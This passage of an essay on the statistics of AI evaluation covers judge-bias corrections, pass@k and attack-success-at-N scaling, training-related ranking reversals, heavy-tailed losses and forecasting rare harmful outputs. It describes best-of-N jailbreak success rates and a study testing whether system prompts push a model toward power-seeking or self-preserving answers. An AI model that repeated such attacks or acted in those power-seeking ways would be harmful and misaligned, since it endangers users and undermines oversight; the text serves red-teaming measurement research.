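After 50 tests, 80% is close enough to 84% for Ben to blame the difference on luck. After 2,000, luck is no longer a believable explanation. Ben decides the tests don't measure safety after all and goes back to his original opinion. Ana got the pass rate she expected and has no reason to doubt the tests. Both would predict the same pass rate for the next thousand tests, but they draw opposite conclusions from that rate.

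The example follows a model by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. The usual result in economics is that two people who see the same unlimited evidence will end up agreeing, whatever they believed at first, provided they know how the evidence relates to the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that in any such case, an arbitrarily small doubt about that relationship can leave the two people with substantially different beliefs. Each person can be almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

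Not every small doubt has this effect. In one family of cases that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, two people differ slightly about which results to expect, and whether they end up agreeing depends on how quickly each person's confidence falls for results further from the expected one. If it falls exponentially, as in a bell curve, they end up agreeing. If it falls more slowly, like a power of the distance, they still disagree, but only slightly when their expectations are close. The paper also shows that if the doubt is small enough, people who would agree without it nearly agree for a long time before they may diverge. Real evaluators might never collect enough data to reach that point. The theorem shows that careful people can disagree permanently, but not how often they do.

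### Correcting a large sample with a small trusted one

A natural reply to all this is that evaluators can measure a systematic error and remove it. They can have people label a small random sample of the answers, see how often the AI judge is wrong, and adjust its scores on the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

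corrected rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

For System A in the earlier example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), or 0.50. For System B it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), also 0.50, which removes the false difference between them.

In practice, evaluators must estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels, which adds uncertainty. An alternative, PPI++, starts with the average of the human labels and adjusts it according to whether the judge scored the labeled answers higher or lower than the rest. The table applies the standard formulas to Systems A and B. For each system, the judge grades 10,000 answers and people also label 200 of them, except in the last row, where only System A's answers have human labels.

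| Method | Average difference found (true value: 0) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | 14 points | 0.7 points |
| Human labels alone | 0 points | 5.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each system | 0 points | 6.6 points |
| PPI++, separate labels for each system | 0 points | 4.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, System A's labels used for both | 23 points | 2.5 points |

Correction removes the bias, but it also removes most of the large sample's apparent precision. With PPI++, 10,000 machine grades and 200 human labels give about the same precision as 310 human labels alone, and more machine grades would barely improve on that. With Rogan–Gladen, the evaluator would have gotten a better estimate by ignoring this judge and using only the human labels. A better judge would help more, but the number of trusted labels would still limit the precision.

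The shortcut in the last row halves the labeling work, but it turns a false difference of 14 points into one of 23, about nine standard errors from zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of failure in real data, comparing two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It summarized the judge's quality as J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. In one comparison, sharing labels between the models produced a confident result in favor of the wrong model.

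Fiedler advises evaluators to check whether J differs between models before sharing labels, but warns that similar values don't guarantee that sharing is safe. For example, J is 0.6 for both systems A and B, so an evaluator who ran only this check would have shared labels between them.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points out that if a judge adds the same amount to every system's score, the error cancels when an evaluator compares two systems. No correction is necessary in that case. The same paper notes that prediction-powered methods, which include PPI++, are known to fail if the human-labeled answers are not a random selection. An evaluator who sends only the difficult answers to human experts would have this problem, which is Meng's selection bias in a much smaller sample. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adds that its own correction may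 not protect groups missing from the labeled data.

The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* treats human judgment as the truth and assumes that people agree or have some rule for settling their differences. If two evaluators hire experts who define a harmful answer differently, both can correct a judge perfectly against their own experts' labels and their evaluations will still disagree.

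## The view that scores change meaning as attempts are added

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same harmful requests with the same grader and correctly report very different success rates, because one made each request once and the other made it a hundred times.

In programming and mathematics, researchers call this kind of score pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Red-teamers, who test models by attacking them, use the same mathematics for ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts. It is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts gets a harmful answer. Because the quantity being measured changes with k or N, allowing more attempts doesn't bring an evaluator closer to a true pass rate, and evaluators who allow different numbers of attempts shouldn't expect their scores to match.

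### From one item to a whole test

If each independent attempt at an item succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one item

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A test contains many items, each with its own p, and the test's score is the average of this expression over all of them. The score can't be calculated from the average p alone. For example, two models can both score 1% on a single attempt but have different pass rates with 100 attempts. If the first model has a p of 1% on every item, its pass rate rises to 63%. If the second has a p of 100% on one item in a hundred and zero on the others, its pass rate stays at 1%.

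An evaluator who has taken n attempts at an item and seen c successes can estimate pass@k for any k up to n:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Someone who took 100 attempts can therefore work out the rate at 10 and compare it fairly with the result of a colleague who stopped there.

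### How a ranking reverses

Suppose system A complies half the time with 10% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while system B complies 1% of the time with every request. If an attacker tries each request N times, the expected share of requests that succeed at least once is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5^N) for A and 1 − 0.99^N for B.

| Attempts per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
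| 3 | 8.8% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 63.4% |
| 500 | 10.0% | 99.3% |

A looks worse up to the tenth attempt, and B looks worse from the eleventh. Testing more requests won't bring an evaluator who makes one attempt into agreement with one who makes 100. With 1,000 requests, the difference at one attempt is already about five standard errors, and the difference at 100 attempts is about thirty in the opposite direction. Which comparison matters depends on the threat. A user who asks only once is more likely to get a harmful answer from A, but anyone who can automate repeated attempts will get far more harmful answers from B.

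Reversals happen in real tests too. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attack methods on 159 harmful requests. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Augmentation succeeded less often than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but was ahead by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, Augmentation had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

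### When every attempt must succeed

Someone who relies on a model to process invoices needs it to get an invoice right every time, not just at least once in ten tries. The relevant score is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which researchers write as pass^k. For one item that the model gets right with probability p, this is p^k.

This score falls as k grows, and it can reverse a ranking even faster. A model that is right 90% of the time on every task scores 90% for one attempt, 81% for two and 35% for ten. A model that is always right on 85% of tasks and always wrong on the rest scores 85% for any number of attempts, so it ranks higher from two attempts onward. If one success in two attempts were enough, the first model would rank higher, with 99% against 85%.

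*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers estimated how often at least one of four attempts would be right, and how often all four would be.

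OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the at-least-once score (pass@4), 98.4% to 97.9%, but lower on the every-time score, 95.8% to 97.5%. Both differences are within the margins of error, so the reversal may be due to chance. Comparing Astra at two levels of reasoning is more convincing. When it used little reasoning, its at-least-once score stayed at 97.9%, but its every-time score fell from 97.5% to 90.7%. An evaluator who looked only at the at-least-once score would have concluded that the extra reasoning made no difference.

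The benchmark groups its questions into families of four similar ones, and each question is answered four times. Its strictest score counts a family only if all 16 answers are right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on this score (63.0% against 92.4%). The gap would have been about 47 points if each model's errors had been independent and equally likely on every answer, but each model's mistakes cluster on certain questions. Opus 5.5 refused to answer only 1.6% of the time, but those refusals lowered its strictest score by 4.4 points.

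These figures probably understate the models' reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

### Why averages improve so slowly

On a single item, the chance that every attempt fails decays exponentially as attempts are added. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100. Earlier studies of mathematics problems and of attacks on models had found that the average failure rate over many items roughly follows a power law instead, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by about the same factor.

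Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed how both can be true. Suppose that the success probabilities of the items in a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

With an even spread of p, nine attempts leave 10% of items unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. The easy items are solved almost immediately, so after k attempts most of the remaining failures come from items whose p is not much more than 1/k. An even spread always contains some such items.

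The general theorem depends only on how many items have a success probability close to zero. Let f(p) be the density of items at each value of p. If, for small p,

f(p) ≈ C p^(b − 1),

where C and b are positive constants, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. When pass@k is near 100%, −log(pass@k) is almost the same as the failure rate. If very hard items become rarer as a power of p as p approaches zero, the average failure rate falls as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires this pattern among the hardest items.

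The even spread is the case where b and C are both 1. A smaller b means more very hard items and slower progress, because halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when b is 1 and about ten times as many when b is 0.3. Differences between systems can therefore persist over many attempts. If one system's failure rate after k attempts is k^(−1) and another's is k^(−0.3), their success rates are 40 points apart at 10 attempts and 12.5 points apart at 1,000, though the gap eventually closes.

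The theory fits the data Schaeffer and colleagues examined, which came from small language models solving 128 mathematics problems and from attacks on several well-known models using 159 harmful requests. On individual items, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts. Llama 3 8B, the one model whose average failure rate didn't follow a power law, also supports the theory. The attack eventually succeeded on every request within the budget, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average's decline, and it fell faster than any power law.

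### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the hardest items control the curve, an evaluator who can estimate how many there are should be able to predict the score at budgets too expensive to test. Feng and colleagues do this by assuming that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to

p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1).

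Near zero, this has the shape that Schaeffer's theorem requires, with α in the role of b. Averaging over the distribution gives a scaling law for large N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α).

A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so the attack success rate approaches 100% slowly. To make a prediction, the evaluator takes n attempts at each request, estimates α from the number of successes on each, and scales down the failure rate already observed:

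ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if an attack succeeds on 80% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted failure rate at 1,000 attempts is 20% × 0.1^0.4, or 8%, and the predicted success rate is 92%.

Feng and colleagues tried this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. According to the paper's abstract and main results, the average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The introduction puts the new method's error at 1.25 points, and a passage on different budgets gives 1.8 against 9.4. The new method wins by a wide margin in every version.)

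The simpler method puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N. It wrongly treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. For Augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini, it predicted 77% and the Beta method predicted 89%, while the true figure was 93%.

The Beta method has the opposite weakness. It assumes that every request has some chance of success, so every predicted curve rises toward 100% as N grows. If a model will never comply with some requests, the prediction will be too high at a large enough N. A hundred attempts do little to show whether such requests exist, since a request with a 0.1% chance of success also fails all 100 attempts 90% of the time. The estimate of α also applies only to one set of requests, one attack and one judge, so an evaluator who changes any of them has to estimate it again.

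### Do base models overtake their trained versions?

A dispute about how language models learn to reason concerns a reversal like that of systems A and B. Developers often improve a base model by having it attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for correct ones, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the trained models beat their base models when each had a single attempt but fell behind when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

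Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some of them and doesn't teach it new ones. By contrast, the distilled model they tested, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, stayed well above its base model throughout the curve.

One objection is that the base models were guessing. The answer to a mathematics problem is often a single number, and a model with hundreds of attempts may reach it through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the base model's solutions to problems it rarely solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, 24 of the 25 they checked had at least one sound solution. They also found the reversal in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass all the tests.

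*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raised this objection. It counted a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and by that measure reinforcement learning improved results at every k. That is a sensible thing to measure, but it is a different quantity, so the result doesn't show that the original curves were wrong.

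Later papers disagreed in much the same way. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve and seldom expands it. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposed a two-stage account that allows for both shrinkage and expansion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave one reason for the limit, which is that the model learns nothing in standard training from problems it never solves, because they never earn a reward. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributed the shrinkage to borderline problems, on which a limited number of training samples can commit the model to the wrong answer.

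Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argued that some loss is unavoidable. In Liu's mathematical model, training shifts probability between strategies for solving problems. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, any shift that raises the single-attempt score must make some other problem harder. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favor it without making any problem harder.

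### Whether the crossings are real

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the curves really cross, as much of this debate had assumed. An evaluator calculates pass@50 and pass@51 from the same answers, so their errors are nearly identical, and separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Yang required joint evidence that a trained model led at low k and trailed at higher k. Of nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after Yang corrected for testing nine models.

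The maximum length of an answer also affected the result. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that hits the limit before reaching a conclusion counts as wrong. Yang compared one small trained model with its base model on the same 1,000 problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the curves did not cross. At 16,000 they appeared to cross, but the evidence was too weak to confirm it. At 32,000 the crossing was statistically supported. Two evaluators who use the same k but different length limits are therefore measuring different things.

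With the 32,000-token limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang confirmed that two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model, somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Yang found no good evidence that two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind. Yang also trained four versions of another small model with reinforcement learning. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

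Training helped on hard problems on average, and most of them did not become harder, but its effects varied widely. The base model had solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of Yang's 1.5-billion-parameter models solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which a trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

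Reports of crossings continue to appear, and some rest on little evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on Qwen3-14B that raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the decline may be one problem.

The reversal therefore occurs in some small models but is not universal. It doesn't settle whether training gives a model new abilities, because the answer depends on how many attempts a model can take and still count as able to solve a problem. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training makes it succeed every time, the ability will look new at pass@256 but not at pass@10,000,000, where the base model will also succeed. The experiments by Yue and colleagues and by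 Yang used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

### The case against pass@k

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue against ever using pass@k to rank models, mainly because it is unstable, especially when k is close to the number of attempts. If the two are equal, each problem scores either 0 or 1, and one lucky answer can turn a 0 into a 1.

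Their alternative uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a model gets a question right on a single attempt. Starting from no prior information, c correct answers in n attempts give an estimate of

(c + 1)/(n + 2)

for that question. Ten out of ten gives 92%, not 100%, which leaves room for the possibility that the eleventh answer would be wrong. The model's score is the average over all questions, with an interval around it, and the evaluator declares a winner only if the intervals don't overlap. Without prior information, this produces exactly the same ranking as ordinary average accuracy. The gain is in the intervals, which remain sensible for small samples.

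The researchers collected 80 attempts per problem from each of 11 models on several mathematics competitions and checked how soon each method's ranking settled into its final order. On HMMT'25, their method took 44 attempts on average and the best version of pass@k took about 70. On BrUMO'25, the figures were 27 and 49. Ranking models with similar accuracy took far more data. In a simulation with 30 questions, separating a model with 60.8% accuracy from one with 62.1% took 199 attempts per question.

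However, the "final order" was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 attempts, which is pass@1. Hariri and colleagues were thus judging pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 by how well they estimated a different quantity. For systems A and B, the pass@100 ranking would never converge to the single-attempt ranking, however much data the evaluator collected, because the systems' true order is different at 100 attempts. All the methods did eventually agree in one of the paper's simulations, but this can only happen when the models rank in the same order at every k involved. The paper gives good reason not to use pass@8 as a substitute for average accuracy, but little reason for a red-teamer to stop asking what happens after 1,000 attempts.

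### How often curves can cross, and where they end

Two pass@k curves can cross more than once, but Liu proved an upper limit on the number of crossings. The limit comes from comparing, for each probability x between 0 and 1, the share of items on which each system succeeds with probability x or less. The curves can cross at most as many times as the system with the larger share changes as x rises.

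System A has the larger share when x is below 1% (90% against 0%), and system B has the larger share from 1% up to 50% (100% against 90%). Because the lead changes only once, their curves can cross only once, so an evaluator who has seen them cross knows they won't cross again.

Training can cause at most one crossing if it leaves the problems in the same order of difficulty. Yang's two competition problems, which began level and ended at 105 and 0 successes, suggest that real training doesn't preserve this order, so further crossings are possible. For example, two crossings occur if system C gives in on 50% of attempts for 10% of requests and on 0.2% of attempts for the rest, while system D gives in on 1% of attempts for 80% of requests and never for the others.

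| Attempts per request | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 26.3% | 50.7% |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | 80.0% |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts would call D the weaker system, but one who stopped at 1 or 1,000 would call it the stronger one.

Every such curve levels off. As k grows, (1 − p)^k shrinks toward zero for any item with a positive p and stays at 1 for an item with a p of zero, so pass@k approaches the share of items on which success is possible. The gap between A and B settles at 90 points and the gap between C and D at 20. If two systems can each succeed on every item, the gap between them closes, though closing it may take an impractical number of attempts.

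The same arithmetic can produce the growing gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between their graders. Suppose the keyword check passes 5% of the answers to every request and the Qwen3 grader passes 0.7%. At one attempt, the expected success rates are 5% and 0.7%. At 100 attempts, they are 99% and 50%, very close to the observed 100% and 50%. The fit is looser at one attempt, where the keyword check found no successes on 50 requests. A 5% pass rate would produce that result only about 8% of the time.

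With these pass rates, success rates would exceed 99% under both graders by 1,000 attempts. The researchers could check whether the gap would close by making another 300 attempts at each of the 25 requests on which the Qwen3 grader had not yet passed an answer. If the pass rate is 0.7%, about 22 of those requests should get at least one passing answer.

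## The view that a few extreme cases decide the result

Some evaluations depend on extremes, such as the most dangerous answer in a test or the longest task an AI agent can finish. Two evaluators can sample from the same pool, grade the same way and still find very different extremes. In some cases, more data moves their results further apart.

### The largest of n values

Suppose two evaluators each draw n values from the same distribution and report the largest. The larger of their two reports is the maximum of all 2n values, and on average the two reports add up to twice the expected maximum of n values. It follows that

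average gap = 2 × (expected maximum of 2n values − expected maximum of n values).

The disagreement therefore grows only if doubling a large sample raises the maximum by more than doubling a small one does. Whether this happens depends on the tail of the distribution.

On a bell curve, very large values are so rare that each doubling of the sample size n adds less to the maximum than the one before. The maximum grows roughly like √(2 ln n) standard deviations, and the gap slowly shrinks. In an exponential distribution, each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.69 times the mean, and the gap stays constant. In a power-law distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), where a is the tail index. Each doubling multiplies the maximum by about 2^(1/a), so the maximum and the gap both grow like n^(1/a).

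The table gives the expected maximum, with the average gap between two evaluators in brackets. The units are standard deviations for the bell curve, multiples of the mean for the exponential, and multiples of the smallest possible value for the power law.

| Values per evaluator | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 (0.48) | 5.2 (1.38) | 18 (15) |
| 10,000 | 3.9 (0.33) | 9.8 (1.39) | 177 (147) |
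| 1,000,000 | 4.9 (0.27) | 14.4 (1.39) | 1,772 (1,468) |

With a tail index of 2, a hundred times as much data makes the gap ten times as wide, but the gap stays at about 83% of the expected maximum. If the values are losses in dollars, the two reports therefore differ by more dollars but by the same ratio.

### Averages that one value can move

Extreme values can also dominate an average. Imagine an AI agent that buys goods for a company, and suppose the chance that it loses more than x dollars in one run is x^(−a) for any x above 1. If a is 1.5, the true average loss is $3 per run. Part of that average comes from losses so large that they happen less than once in n runs, and for this distribution their share is exactly

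n^(1/a − 1).

At a = 1.5, such losses make up 22% of the true average for n = 100 and 4.6% for n = 10,000. An evaluator who makes n runs should expect one such loss but could easily get none or three, so the error in the sample average shrinks at about the same rate as these losses' share of the true average.

For a between 1 and 2, the error shrinks more slowly than under the square-root law. Halving it normally takes four times as much data, but it takes eight times as much at a = 1.5, 64 times at a = 1.2 and about 2,000 times at a = 1.1. Two evaluators' estimates will still converge, but perhaps not within any affordable budget. Until then, most evaluators will report too low a figure, because most samples miss the largest losses. Their error bars will also be too narrow, because the usual formula estimates the spread from the same sample.

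If a is below 1, the true average is infinite, and the sample average grows like n^(1/a − 1). At a = 0.8, ten thousand times as much data raises a typical sample average tenfold, and the typical gap between two evaluators grows just as fast. At a = 0.5, all the losses together add up, on average, to only about twice the largest one, however many runs the evaluator makes.

### Scores with a ceiling

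Accuracy can't behave like this, because scores between 0 and 1 always have a finite variance. Heavy tails also can't explain the 50-point gap that Nguyen and colleagues found between their graders, because each of their requests counted as either 0 or 1.

Money, time and harm have no such built-in limit, but they do have practical ones, since an agent can't lose more than the account holds. Any limit makes the variance finite, but the square-root law applies only once the sample is large enough to include losses near the limit. In the example with a = 1.5, an agent would empty a $1 million account about once in a billion runs. Until an evaluator has made roughly that many runs, the average will improve at the slower rate.

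How heavy the tails of real AI losses are is a separate question, and little of the evidence in this area bears on it directly. A few items can carry a total even without a heavy tail, however. Consider a test of 200 freelance jobs, of which 190 pay $100 each and ten pay $10,000 each. The ten large jobs make up 84% of the money. If an evaluator scores a model by the share of the money it earns, the test is about as informative as one with this many equally paid jobs:

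(sum of the payments)² / (sum of the squared payments) = 14.

For a model that completes each job half the time, the standard error is 13 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if the evaluator just counted completed jobs. Two evaluators applying these different scoring rules to the same results could easily rank a pair of models differently.

Speed raises the same difficulty. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gave people eight hours of working time to make a script for training a language model run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two AI models to help. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

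That result comes from one task, so more participants would make the figure more precise only for this script, as with repeated runs of one scenario. Adding tasks would help, but the result could then depend on whether the evaluator reports the mean or the median. If an AI model makes nine tasks 1.2 times as fast and a tenth task 100 times as fast, the mean speed-up is about 11 and the median is 1.2. An evaluator whose ten tasks didn't include the unusual one would report 1.2 by either measure.

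### Failures that only one evaluator has seen

Evaluators often ask whether a model ever does something, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Suppose it does so on one prompt in 10,000, and two evaluators each try n different prompts. Each evaluator has a probability q = (1 − 0.0001)^n of never seeing the failure, so the probability that exactly one of them sees it is 2q(1 − q).

| Prompts per evaluator | Neither sees the failure | Exactly one does | Both do |
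|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 6,900 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 30,000 | 0.2% | 9% | 90% |
| 100,000 | almost 0% | 0.01% | 99.99% |

As the number of prompts grows, the disagreement rises and then falls. For a failure with rate p, it peaks at about 0.69/p prompts, where a single evaluator has an even chance of seeing the failure at least once. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts on one prompt, except that here every trial is a new prompt.

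At 100 prompts, the evaluators almost always agree that the failure doesn't happen, and they are both wrong because their tests were too small to catch it. Much of the later conflict would disappear if they reported failure rates with confidence intervals instead of whether they had seen a failure. An evaluator who finds no failures in n trials can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 1,000 trials that limit is 0.3%, so the result is compatible with a colleague's one failure in 1,000, a rate of 0.1%.

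More data, then, eventually ends the dispute over any single failure. But a model can fail in many ways, some far rarer than others. As the samples grow, both evaluators find the common failures and start to disagree about rarer ones. Suppose the r-th most common kind of failure occurs at a rate proportional to r^(−1.5), with no limit on the number of kinds. With 100 times as much data, the number of kinds that only one evaluator has seen would be about 22 times as large, though the disputed kinds would be increasingly rare. At any large sample size, about 74% of the kinds on the evaluators' combined list would come from only one of them.

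Language follows this kind of pattern. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies how much of a text consists of tokens that occur in it only once. If the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to r^(−α), that share falls like m^(1/α − 1) in a text of m tokens. The paper reports an α of about 1 for two collections of English prose, which means the share hardly falls, and 1.5 for solutions to programming problems. We can only guess whether the failures of AI models are distributed in the same way, but there is no obvious reason to expect the list of possible failures to be short.

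### Forecasting the worst of many queries

After release, a company's model answers far more queries than any evaluator can test, so its worst answer will probably be worse than the worst one in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how much worse.

They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior in question, instead of recording whether the query succeeded. Two queries may both fail to elicit the behavior in a small test even though one has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the other 0.00001%. These probabilities show how close the test came to eliciting it.

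To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then look at how quickly high scores become rare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for a broad class of distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly in a straight line at the top end:

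ln(share of queries above ψ) ≈ r − sψ,

where r and s are constants. The method, which they call Gumbel-tail after one of the standard distributions for maxima, fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the line implies that −ln Q(n) shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/s).

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above one in a million and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the threshold has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in size by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query should have an elicitation probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

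Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers calculated how likely each of four Claude models was to answer with a particular harmful sentence. They divided the queries into separate evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They made each forecast using only an evaluation set, then checked it against the actual result in the deployment set.

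They compared the method with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set, so ordinary queries largely determine its prediction for extreme ones. They also tested whether 100,000 system prompts (background instructions for a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

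| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, harmful queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of harmful queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, system prompts | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better on every row. It was also less likely to give false reassurance, underestimating the highest elicitation probability for harmful queries 34% of the time, against 72% for the log-normal forecast. But an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. A few very bad forecasts seem to have raised the average, because 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 2,500 on average.

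The paper acknowledges that forecasts based on ten values are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the evaluation set. In the example above, a second evaluator's top 0.1% might start at 0.003% instead of 0.01%. That evaluator would forecast a worst case of about 0.3% among 100,000 queries instead of 1.7%. A threefold difference in the test would become a sixfold difference in the forecast.

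The researchers used many evaluation sets to forecast the share of harmful queries above a threshold. Averaging these forecasts cut the Gumbel-tail error from 0.80 to 0.38, so much of that error came from chance in the choice of queries, which more data can reduce. The log-normal error fell only from 3.7 to 3.5, as would be expected if it were systematic.

For the same quantity, the log-normal error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the Gumbel-tail error fell from 0.84 to 0.76. Two evaluators with the same data but different assumptions about the tail would probably have disagreed more with the larger sets. Part of the rise in log-normal error may have come from predicting rarer behaviors, because the researchers made forecasts only for behaviors too rare to expect in the evaluation set, and those were rarer when the set was larger.

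More data helped the Gumbel-tail forecasts of the highest elicitation probability. With 100 evaluation queries and 10,000 deployment queries, the method's error was no lower than that of the log-normal method (2.15 against 2.10), perhaps because the ten highest scores out of 100 are not very extreme. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail error fell to 1.29, while the log-normal error was still 2.03.

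A more realistic experiment sampled 100 to 500 whole answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for useful information. The average error in forecasting the highest elicitation probability was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for an evaluator who assumed that no later query would be worse than the worst one in the test. When that probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the change 75% of the time.

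All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts in response to the model, and a line fitted to past queries doesn't account for that. The deployment sets were also at most about a thousand times as large as the evaluation sets, and much smaller than the billions of queries a popular model receives.

### Estimating probabilities of one in a billion

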